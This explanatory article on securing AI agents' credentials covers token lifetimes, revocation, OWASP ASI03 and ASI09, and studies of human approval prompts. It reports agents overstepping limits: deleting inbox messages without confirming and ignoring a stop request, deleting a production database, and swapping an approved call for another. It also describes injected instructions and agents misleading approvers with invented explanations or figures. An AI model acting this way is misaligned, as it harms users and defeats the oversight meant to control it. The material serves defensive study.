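Both attackers have real counterparts. The first resembles Microsoft's five-minute case. For the second, TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an intruder who stole credentials from Microsoft's automated build system and used them in mid-May 2026 to publish malicious Python packages. About a month later, the intruder allegedly used the same credentials, which Microsoft had apparently not replaced, to compromise 73 Microsoft repositories.

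Shortening a token's lifetime helps more when the attacker takes longer to use it. If a leak is equally likely at any point in a token's lifetime *L*, the chance that the token still works after a delay *d* is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero once *d* exceeds *L*. A one-hour token has a 92% chance of still working after five minutes. Reducing that chance to 50% would take ten-minute tokens, and an agent that runs all day would then request 144 tokens a day instead of 24. A company with thousands of agents could not let its authorization server fail, because every agent would stop within ten minutes.

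The calculation assumes that only the access token leaked, without a refresh token. In the Entra case, the agent found the client secret and could request tokens as long as that secret worked, so limiting each token to one hour made no difference.

### Rotation

A team can also rotate keys on a schedule, and the same formula applies. If Maria's company replaced its key every 90 days, the key would still work for the three-week attacker 77% of the time. If the company replaced it every 30 days, it would work 30% of the time, and if every three weeks, it would never work. None of these schedules would do much to stop the attacker at 9:05.

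Most of the cost is staff time. To avoid an outage, a team normally issues the new key, installs it everywhere and only then cancels the old one, so both work for a while. The overlap is harmless in routine rotation, but after a leak it gives the intruder extra time, and the team has to choose between leaving the old key active and breaking whatever still depends on it. Cloudflare responded to the Drift breach with new rotation rules for outside integrations, which make replacing keys routine instead of an emergency.

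In the ConnectWise attack, intruders added new application secrets set to expire in 2028, which would have kept working for more than a year after a company replaced the stolen secret. At one organisation, an application had also assigned itself a top-level administrator role, so responders have to check an application's roles as well as its secrets.

### Revocation

Revocation cancels a credential without necessarily replacing it. Revoking an API key is simple because the service looks up the key on each request and refuses it if the owner has cancelled it. Access tokens are harder to revoke. Some services check every token with the authorization server, so a revocation takes effect at once, but each request needs an extra check and fails if that server is down. Other services verify the token's digital signature themselves, which is faster, but they keep accepting a revoked token until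 it expires. With these services, often the best a company can do is revoke the refresh token and wait out the access token's last hour, which is another reason to keep access tokens short-lived.

Speed matters more than method when an attacker finds a leaked key within minutes. GitHub scans public repositories for known kinds of secret and alerts the owner, but the owner still has to cancel the key. GitGuardian argues for automatic revocation, because a ticket queue with a weekly maintenance window is far too slow. It sells tools for this, but its argument holds for any fresh leak found that quickly. Automatic revocation can take down a working system if the alarm is false or if more programs use the key than anyone remembered, so it is easiest to justify where the team already knows what depends on the key.

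Intruders' behaviour can also trigger revocation. A stolen application credential produces a normal sign-in, so alarms tuned to failed logins don't detect it. But according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), ARTEX then sends bursts of varied requests and rapid retries without trying to hide them. Software that suspends an application's account at such a burst could act in time, while an alert that waits for an analyst probably could not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that future attack tools may be less conspicuous.

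The FBI also advises preserving sign-in logs before revoking an intruder's access, as long as this doesn't delay urgent containment. A company that already copies its logs to a separate system can revoke access immediately without losing them.

### Tokens that work only for their holder

A sender-constrained token is useless to a thief who has only the token, because the holder must also prove with each request that it has a private key. OAuth has two standard ways to provide this proof.

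With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program creates a private and public key pair. It signs its token request with the private key, and the authorization server records a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each later request, the program signs a new proof that includes the type of request, the address, the time and the token it is using. The service checks that the proof was signed with the key fingerprinted in the token. A thief who copies only the token can't sign a new proof, and a copied proof expires quickly and works only for its original address.

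Mutual TLS moves the proof into the encrypted connection. On an ordinary secure website only the server shows a certificate, but in mutual TLS the program shows one too. The authorization server ties the token to the program's certificate, and the service refuses the token on any connection made without it.

Signing takes little computing time. The main burden of DPoP is that every service an agent uses has to support it. To block repeated proofs, a service must also store recent ones, and its clock has to agree roughly with the program's. Mutual TLS needs a certificate for each program and a system to issue, renew and revoke them. Many companies also pass web traffic through an intermediary that ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the application, and they have to configure that intermediary to pass on the certificate's details. Mutual TLS therefore suits a company's own servers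 better than a personal agent on a laptop.

Binding the tokens to private keys would have protected Drift's customers only if Salesloft had kept those keys out of the intruders' reach. The intruders would have stolen any key stored beside the tokens. Special hardware can sign with a key without releasing it, but an intruder who controls the machine can still use the hardware to sign.

DPoP alone would not have stopped the Entra intrusion, because an agent with the client secret could have created its own key pair and received a valid token bound to it. The better fix there is to remove the secret. According to Infobae, Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let the cloud platform authenticate an application so that developers have no credential to store in the code. For services that don't support managed identities, Microsoft recommends rotating secrets and limiting their lifetime.

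Neither form of binding protects against prompt injection. If a malicious bug report causes Maria's agent to send a request she didn't intend, the agent still signs it with the correct key.

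## OWASP ASI03: inherited identity and abused privilege

A private key can prove which agent is using a token, but the agent's owner may still have given it far more access than its work requires. In December 2025 OWASP, the software security foundation, published a list of the ten main security risks of AI agents. The third entry, "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (ASI03, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative), covers this problem.

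### How OWASP made the list

OWASP already had a Top 10 for language model applications, including an entry called Excessive Agency. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they wanted to go deeper into the security of agents that plan and act for themselves.

Contributors drafted ASI03 in public on GitHub. Ken Huang wrote the first version, in a file still named "Privilege Compromise". Kellen Carl rewrote it, and Keren Katz, who co-led the list, reviewed his changes. Carl had cut the attack scenarios to keep readers' attention on the risks and defences, but he restored them at Katz's request.

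OWASP (2025) says the list took over a year of work and had more than 100 contributors. A review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon assessed it. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, JPMorgan and Airbus took part in a public consultation. Several leading contributors work for companies that sell security products. Katz was at Tenable, and the board member Michael Bargury is chief technology officer of Zenity. They see attacks that others miss, but their companies gain when customers worry about agents.

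The table gives the ten entries and the incident that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario cite for each.

| Code | Entry | What goes wrong | Incident cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
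| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent has, or passes on, more authority than it should | None by name |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious or altered | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later work | Gemini memory attack |
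| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None by name |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads through linked agents | None by name |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful | None by name |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose | Replit, where an agent deleted a production database |

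### The attribution gap

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, traces the risk to a mismatch between agents and identity systems designed for people. An agent without its own identity works in an "attribution gap", where nobody can reliably connect an action to the agent that took it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds that attackers can use these gaps to gain more rights.

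The gap affects permissions as well as logs. Suppose Maria's agent logs in to the customer database as Maria. The database administrator can't write a rule that lets Maria export customer records but refuses her agent, because both use the same account. If the agent misbehaves, the administrator can't block it without blocking Maria too. PointGuard AI therefore argues that real least privilege is impossible until agents have their own identities.

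Shared service accounts have the same fault, because a rule for one agent applies to every agent on the account. OWASP warns in its companion guide that machine accounts may also lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session.

Token Security, which sells identity protection for AI agents, found that 65% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had live credentials. The figure doesn't show how much access each credential grants. Unused credentials are the easiest to deal with because revoking them interrupts nobody's work. Until then, any activity on them is a reason to investigate.

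PointGuard AI names five patterns of abuse in ASI03. An agent may hand its full access to a helper or keep credentials in memory after a task. A weaker agent may steer a stronger one. A permission may go out of date while an agent is still using it. An impostor may register as a trusted agent.

### A manager agent and its worker

Unscoped inheritance happens when one agent gives another all of its access for a narrow job. Suppose a company uses a manager agent for billing, with a token that lets it read and cancel invoices, issue refunds and email customers. The company has 12,000 invoices on file, averaging $400 each, and 300 are overdue.

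The manager starts a worker agent to find out how much money is overdue. The worker only needs permission to read invoices, but the manager passes along its own token because that is simplest. Its message asks the worker to "clear up the overdue invoices and report the total", and the worker takes "clear up" to mean "cancel".

| | Worker holds the manager's token | Worker holds a 15-minute token that can only read invoices |
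|---|---|---|
| It misunderstands the message | It cancels 300 invoices worth $120,000 and emails the customers | The billing service refuses the first cancellation |
| The largest error it could make alone | Cancelling all 12,000 invoices, worth $4.8 million, and issuing refunds | Reporting a wrong total |
| An invoice contains text telling AI agents to pay a refund | It can pay the refund | It can't pay, but it may repeat the text in its report |
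| Someone copies the token from a log | The thief can cancel, refund and send email until the manager's token expires | The thief can read invoices for up to 15 minutes |

The worker is equally likely to misread the message in both columns. The consequences differ only if the billing service refuses the request. If the manager had passed on its full token with a "read only" note, the worker could still have cancelled the invoices.

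Limiting the worker's permissions doesn't limit the manager's. If the worker copies the hostile text from the invoice into its report, the manager reads it while holding a token that can pay refunds. The company could lower that risk by having the worker return a single number, which leaves no room for instructions.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that the software starting a helper agent also give that agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The paper applies this rule to tools, data and contact with other agents. Data is a concern because an agent can share too much of it without passing on any credential. O'Reilly's article *Who Authorized That?* describes a bank whose planning agent writes a daily report on available cash, assigning the charts to one helper and the wording to another. The charting agent doesn't need individual account data, and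 the writing agent doesn't need the model behind the forecast, but both may receive this information if nothing limits what the planner passes on.

The article also acknowledges that today's agent software makes narrow delegation hard to enforce. Scope attenuation, which means narrowing authority at each step down a chain, needs support from the systems that issue and check the tokens. Maria's company could also misjudge what the job needs. If the due dates were stored with the customer records, the worker's narrow token would fail, and an engineer in a hurry might restore the full one.

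Sotiropoulos gives an example of an accidental leak. A coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token for managing repository settings, and the token passes to a less privileged coordinating agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker who can send requests to the coordinating agent could then make a private repository public or delete it.

### Cached logins and a helpful charting tool

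Snyk's *Identity and privilege abuse*, a lesson for developers from a security company, combines two of the patterns in an invented case. Simone, an engineer at a health technology company, sets up an agent called OpsBot to manage cloud systems at night. OpsBot can create cloud accounts and replace secrets, and it keeps its credentials in memory so that long jobs don't stop to ask for a login.

Jake, a data scientist, is allowed to use only DataVizBot, an agent that draws charts, but DataVizBot can exchange messages with another agent, OpsBot. Through DataVizBot, Jake asks OpsBot for a temporary cloud role to run some data processing. OpsBot accepts the request because it came from another internal agent, then creates the role and sends back the credentials. Jake uses them to open the personnel database. He then has DataVizBot search OpsBot's memory, which still contains secrets from earlier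 maintenance work.

OpsBot is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's essay. It had the right to create the role, and nothing checked whether Jake did, which he did not. The memory problem is separate. Wiping OpsBot's memory after the maintenance would have kept Jake from reading the old secrets, but OpsBot could still have logged in again and created the role for him.

Snyk's remedy for the steering problem is to authorize each privileged action based on who originally asked for it. Here, the check must use Jake's rights. Checking DataVizBot's rights would be misleading because it works for many people, and checking OpsBot's would always pass. Jake's identity therefore has to stay with the request through both agents, as it would in a delegation token.

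The check also has to cover reading OpsBot's memory, because a system that guards only account creation would deny the role but still expose the secrets. Carl's draft proposed fetching the credentials from a vault for each server login, so that they never enter the agent's memory. That works only if the software around the model fetches them.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* describes a demonstration in which a research agent, the weaker of two agents and malicious from the start, hid instructions in its answer to a financial agent, which then bought ten shares without authorization. The user saw only a summary of the news. Checking the requester's rights would not have prevented this if the user was entitled to trade. Requiring the user to confirm every purchase could have, provided the confirmation came from outside the agents' conversation.

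### Permission checked early and used late

A "time of check to time of use" fault occurs when a program checks that an action is allowed but performs it after the permission has changed. Agents are prone to this fault because their tasks can run for hours. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recounts OWASP's example of a purchasing agent that gets approval for a workflow and keeps using the same token after the user's spending limit is reduced. OWASP calls this Workflow Authorization Drift.

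For example, an agent receives a two-hour token at 9:00 that allows it to spend up to $10,000. At 9:30 the finance department cuts the limit to $2,000. At 10:00 the agent orders $8,000 of equipment, and the supplier's system checks the token, finds it valid and accepts the order. No one has stolen or leaked anything, and every check was correct under the limit in force when the token was issued.

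A 15-minute token would have solved the problem here, because the agent would have needed a new one before ordering, and the server would have applied the lower limit. But if the limit changed at 9:59, an agent ordering at 10:00 could still be using a token with the old limit. OWASP recommends authorizing each action again, in addition to limiting permissions to one task and a short period. A company can require the extra check for orders and payments but not for browsing a catalogue.

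Even then, two $1,500 orders placed at the same instant could each pass a check against a $2,000 limit. The system that holds the budget can prevent this by checking and deducting the amount in a single step, so that only $500 remains when it checks the second order.

Facts an agent has verified can go out of date, just as its permissions can. *Time-of-Check Time-of-Use Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper about agents that verify a file or a service's reply, then use it after an attacker has changed it. Asking the authorization server again would not reveal the change, because the agent is still allowed to use the file. The agent has to check the contents again or work from the copy it verified.

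### False agent identities

An attacker can also register a fake agent that other agents assume is legitimate. PointGuard AI gives the example of one named "Admin Helper". An agent that picks its helpers by name and description may send the fake agent tasks, data or tokens.

If anyone in a company can add an agent to the internal directory, an agent's listed name does not prove its identity. An identified person or system should approve each agent before it is listed, and other agents should verify its cryptographic credential before handing it work. *Agent-Native Applications* suggests verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about an identity, as one possible basis for this check. The paper also warns of Sybil attacks, in which one attacker creates many identities to gain influence. Signed credentials do not prevent these attacks if the directory issues them to anyone.

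This pattern is close to ASI07, the entry on communication between agents. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI07 with an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copy of a real agent's description and then intercepts instructions.

### The Asana exposure of June 2025

Companies use Asana to plan projects and track tasks. Its MCP server lets AI assistants work with that information. Asana's examples include finding a user's incomplete tasks for the week and creating a new task in a project.

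On 4 June 2025 Asana discovered that a bug in this server could show one customer's data to another customer's users. UpGuard (2025) quotes the company's disclosure, which warned of exposure "to other Asana MCP users" and did not attribute the bug to an outside attack. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, team information, comments and uploaded files.

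Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that Asana told customers on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery, and that the server was back online on 17 June. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* estimates that the bug had been live for a month. Asana asked customers to check their logs and their AI tools' output, and to report any data that wasn't theirs. When Mashable published, it was unclear whether a major breach had occurred.

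The accounts agree that exposure was limited to the MCP user's permissions. This presumably means the user whose data leaked, since nobody has permissions in a stranger's account. If so, a company that had connected an administrator's account risked much more than one that had connected an assistant with access to a single project. Least privilege would have reduced the loss even though the customers did not cause the bug.

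*OWASP ASI03 Explained*, by Zealynx, a firm that sells security audits, calls the Asana incident the textbook ASI03 case and argues that the agent inherited authority that crossed customer boundaries. Asana's public account does not establish that. The company described a bug in its server's code but did not explain how the server mixed up its customers. The incident loosely matches ASI03, because people could reach data that their identity gave them no right to see. On the published facts, it matches none of the five patterns. No agent handed its access to another, no permission went out of date and no impostor was involved. If the server had kept one customer's session and reused it for another, that would be privilege kept in memory, but Asana hasn't said so.

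An ordinary website can also show one customer another's records, and the remedy is the same. The server has to check on every request which customer is asking and which one owns the data. Zealynx also claims that separating customers in the software that connects to the MCP server would have blocked the exposure. That software runs on the receiving customer's side, so it could have hidden other companies' records from the user only after Asana's server had sent them to the wrong company.

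### Matching defences to patterns

Snyk recommends six defences, and PointGuard AI's shorter list overlaps with them. Three of Snyk's directly address particular patterns. The table adds a check on agents' identities, because none of the six would keep an impostor out of a directory.

| Pattern | Most direct defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unscoped inheritance | A short-lived credential limited to one task | Someone has to know in advance what the task needs |
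| Privilege kept in memory | Separate memory for each user and task, wiped afterwards | Copies of the secret may remain in logs |
| A weaker agent steers a stronger one | A check of the original requester's rights before each privileged action | The requester may have the rights while an attacker's text prompts the request |
| Permission checked early and used late | A new check at the moment of the action | The system that holds the current limit may be unavailable |
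| False agent identity | Controlled registration and a credential that other agents can verify | An attacker may take over a genuine agent |

The other three defences apply to several patterns. One is a credential that states who may use it, for which action, on which resource and for what purpose. A service can check the first three against the request. Purpose is harder to check, because a request to read 12,000 invoices looks the same whether the agent is adding up debts or copying the customer list. The company would have to express the purpose as a rule the service can test, such as a limit on the number of records.

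Snyk also advises monitoring how privileges pass between agents and raising an alert when an agent asks for more rights than usual. This would probably have flagged DataVizBot's request for a cloud role. It would not flag the billing worker that received the manager's token, because the worker never asked for anything. To catch that case, the monitor has to compare the permissions a helper receives with the task it was given.

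The last defence is human approval for high-impact actions such as payments or changes to credentials. Carl's draft acknowledged that approval slows automated work. OWASP covers how people come to approve harmful actions under a separate risk, ASI09.

The OWASP list also introduces a broader principle, "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency limits what it can decide alone. The billing manager may need permission to issue refunds, but under least agency the company could require it to propose each refund and leave the payment to a person or a fixed rule. The company could also stop the worker from starting agents of its own, which would end the delegation chain there. Least privilege prevents a worker without the refund permission from paying refunds,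 but a manager with that permission is restrained only by limits on its decisions.

### Overlapping entries

The boundaries between the entries are not firm. Fidelis Security, another vendor, presents tool misuse (ASI02) as the successor to the older Excessive Agency entry, while PointGuard AI presents ASI03 as the successor. Fidelis illustrates ASI02 with a support bot that should only look up orders but can issue refunds because its token carries too much access. By Sotiropoulos's definition, the token's excess access falls under ASI03.

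The Amazon Q incident also fits several categories. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors cite it for tool misuse, but the intruder's overprivileged GitHub token belongs under ASI03, and the tampered release is a supply-chain problem, ASI04. The Drift breach involved both stolen tokens and a compromised supplier.

Zealynx answers that the entries call for different fixes. ASI02 concerns how the agent uses a tool, and ASI03 concerns whose authority the tool accepts. Suppose Maria installs a malicious MCP server that reads the passwords in her environment and sends them out through her agent's chat tool. Vetting the server before installation addresses ASI04, running it under an account without her passwords addresses ASI03, and restricting the chat tool to one channel addresses ASI02. Any one of these fixes could have prevented or reduced the loss, so the overlap helps teams that use the list as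 a checklist.

The overlap between OWASP entries makes incidents harder to count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, makes 964 OWASP code assignments across 451 incidents, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 incidents (78%) have more than one code. Adding up the totals for the ten entries would therefore count most incidents at least twice. The registry applies ASI03 broadly, to any incident in which someone abuses delegation, credentials, authorization, identity or inherited privileges.

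### What third place means

The numbers from ASI01 to ASI10 look like a ranking by danger. Sotiropoulos says the method behind them combines evidence from real incidents and exploits with expert views. The launch announcement names an incident for six of the ten entries but none for ASI03, so readers can't use it to check why identity abuse comes third.

Counting reported cases would not settle the ranking either. According to the registry, its codes are a searchable index and should not be treated as a measure of severity or real-world risk. Reports are also likely to miss many ASI03 cases. A deleted database is obvious to everyone who used it, but an agent that uses an inherited token leaves only a record of a valid login. Experts can correct for such gaps, but they also tend to notice the risks their own products address.

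*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's competing framework, describes OWASP's categories as clear and testable. But it criticizes the lists as too narrow, too vague about how attacks appear in practice and difficult to turn into controls. Hyrum Anderson, a senior director at Cisco who sat on OWASP's review board, called the same list "a thoroughly validated foundation".

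Cisco's complaint about controls applies less to ASI03 than to broad entries such as Rogue Agents. An administrator can list every agent, its credentials and the permissions it has used in the past month, then remove the unused permissions. The list would also show which agents share a key or use an employee's login. For those agents, the permissions listed can't be trusted until each agent has its own account.

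## OWASP ASI09: when a person's approval is the weak point

Snyk's last defence against identity abuse was to have a person approve high-impact actions. The ninth entry on the OWASP list, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" (ASI09), covers cases where that person trusts the agent too much. Sotiropoulos describes attackers who use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to get an unsafe or fraudulent action approved. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* adds cases where a misled user gives away sensitive information, such as a password.

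The agent only makes a recommendation, and the person performs what PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* calls the "final, audited action". SecureFlag's developer guide, *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM*, adds that this can hide the agent's part, because the logs show that the user approved. If Maria gives administrator rights to a program on the agent's recommendation, an investigator will later find her name, a successful login and a normal approval.

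This can happen without an attacker. Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* treats ASI09 as the risk that users are harmed by relying too much on an agent's output. In one example, a health agent reports that the user's sleep has improved by 23%, and the user changes when they take a medicine. The agent may have made up the figure after a data request failed.

### A valid token obtained by persuasion

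In the OAuth flow, Maria delegates her authority to the agent at the consent step. Suppose the agent, after reading a hostile bug report, tells her that the weekly summary now needs access to her mail. She opens the genuine login page, enters her second login factor and approves the request. The authorization server then issues a valid token.

Binding that token to a private key does not help because nobody stole the token, and neither does naming both Maria and the agent in it, since both names are correct. These controls protect a grant after Maria makes it, but she made this one based on false information. Approval prompts for single actions have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

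A delegation record shows that the agent acted for Maria but not what it told her. SecureFlag therefore recommends tamper-evident logs of the user's request, the agent's recommendation and the exact action approved. Here, these logs would show that Maria asked for a summary and that the agent proposed the mail access.

### How an agent misleads an approver

One of the five patterns PointGuard AI lists is opaque reasoning, which leaves the person with nothing to check. An agent might ask Maria for permission to change repository settings, saying only that this is "required for the task". She has to either trust it or stop the work.

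Without a confirmation step, a single loosely worded instruction leads directly to a transfer, a deletion or a change of access rights. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) names missing confirmation as one of the two representative forms of the threat, along with consent fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Nothing outside the model enforced that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming. It did not stop when she told it to.

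An agent can also bypass the approval step by claiming that the user asked for a change. That claim was enough in the scenarios of *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval systems.

Emotional manipulation exploits people's tendency to treat a friendly program as a colleague. An agent that Maria has used for months might tell her that her team will miss its deadline unless she pastes the database password into the chat.

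An agent may also invent an explanation. In Sotiropoulos's example, an AI assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A false entry planted in the assistant's memory had influenced that check, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. An agent could likewise claim that the security team had cleared a new tool connection.

The last pattern exploits previews. People expect a preview to change nothing, but one that contacts a web address when it opens can send data out before anyone approves anything. SecureFlag recommends barring previews from making network calls or changing anything.

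### How often people notice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless. If one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Measuring how carefully users review prompts requires planting a request that a careful person would refuse.

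Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That decline measures approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The testers had none of their own projects at risk and may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts.

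In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with deliberately compromised agents. One agent ranked job applicants according to a note hidden in a résumé. Another leaked private information in an email reply and deleted the evidence. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything questionable, counting those who answered "unsure", and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

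A reminder beside every reply raised the first figure to 20%, and an alert that interrupted participants when a suspicious output appeared raised it to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Most tasks did not involve approving a specific action, so the study measures general suspicion more than the quality of approvals.

### More prompts or fewer?

SecureFlag recommends several approval steps before payments, deletions, privilege changes, publication or access to sensitive data, and PointGuard AI also recommends explicit confirmation. The argument for it is that people need a chance to stop an irreversible action, and there was none in the case of the researcher's inbox.

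Resilient Cyber argues that human review no longer works as a meaningful safeguard. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Singapore government agency IMDA, holds people accountable for their agents but calls continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Users also bypass approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have either run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Clicking "don't ask again" is also how passwords ended up in published settings files.

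The two sides mostly have different approval prompts in mind, one thinking of bank transfers and the other of repeated requests to list files. They could agree on asking for approval only when an action has real consequences, if people paid more attention to prompts they saw less often.

### Fewer prompts

Yan's experiment offers little support for that hope. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds oversaw a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on actions that a reviewing model had flagged. The third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

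The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

Part of that gap exists because people who chose "never" no longer saw the prompt, which left a more permissive group to answer it. Counting everyone removes this effect and leaves a smaller gap. With standing rules, 19 of 35 people let the agent read private messages, either by rule or by approval, compared with 12 of 34 who decided case by case. Yan added later recruits to fill the standing-rules group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Unrequested actions are not always harmful either; for example, nearly everyone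 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so a company can't rely on users' confidence to judge whether its prompts work.

The experiment tested standing rules, but sessions of about 11 minutes still averaged nearly 11 prompts, so it doesn't show how people respond to two or three prompts a week. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Those are sensible tests for deciding which actions should require a prompt. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, applies a similar test, leaving all his own coding to automatic review but returning to manual approval for work that touches other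 teams.

### Showing the exact action

A better approval prompt may not help if the danger lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

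The researchers compared four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each person judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
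| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the statement of the combined effect explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain, because the adjusted reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two designs did equally badly, each with 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

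Half the requests in this test were harmful, a share real users never face, so people were probably more alert than usual. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the rates in the table hold, moving from the short description to the full statement would stop about 0.3 more harmful requests and about 58 more legitimate ones per 1,000. If one request in ten were harmful, it would stop about 31 more harmful requests and about 52 more legitimate ones. At 33 seconds each, 100 detailed prompts would also take 55 minutes a day. They are therefore worth using where harm is fairly likely or would be very damaging.

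The prompt must also describe the call that will run. *Approve What, Exactly?* reproduced attacks on four agent systems in which the agent got approval for one call and then submitted another. It proposes computing a fingerprint of every detail of the approved call and running the stored copy. It also recommends building the prompt from the call itself, naming every recipient in the prompt's title and collapsing the agent's own text. All its approvers were simulated or language models, so it has no evidence on how people respond to such a prompt.

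### Approval on a separate device

Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained* suggests sending the confirmation for a high-stakes action to another device, and a standard protocol exists for this. It also proposes limiting the number of prompts per session and having an operator take over once the limit is reached.

A phone prompt protects against an agent, or an intruder in its control panel, that can click "approve" or switch confirmations off, as DepthFirst's script did in OpenClaw. It also interrupts the run of quick clicks, but it doesn't correct a false explanation. If the phone repeats the agent's text, Maria sees the same false explanation again, so the details need to come from the service that will carry out the action. Zealynx offers no measurements of how well a separate device works.

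### Automatic review

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge each action before it runs. Anthropic tested the classifier on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its tester study, and it blocked 937 (89%). Human testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The classifier also stopped a case of excess authority inside Anthropic. Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. A tired engineer could easily have approved the request because it, like the task, was about billing access.

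Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and improvements cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of hidden instructions, none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. This is weak evidence that the classifier helped, because attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

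An automatic reviewer helps less if it only warns a person. The model in Yan's second group flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier blocks the action, and the agent usually looks for a safer route. But the agent can also ask the user for permission, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A persistent or hijacked agent's request can therefore still reach a person who approves nearly everything.

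### "Allow access to mail"

Permission screens often describe access in broad categories. Yan tested how well such categories capture what a tool does, using 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. Sorting the tools into read, write and administrator access matched the human labels exactly for 16.7% of the tools, while a language model that read each tool's description matched 72.5%.

Suppose Maria wants her agent to tell Lena, a contact at a supplier, how many customers last week's fault affected. The agent could ask for access to Maria's mail or for permission to send one message.

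| | "Allow report-agent to access your mail?" | "Send one email to lena@supplier.example: 'The fault affected 212 customers.' No attachments. Expires at 17:00." |
|---|---|---|
| What Maria grants | Reading, sending and deleting any mail until she revokes access | One message to one address |
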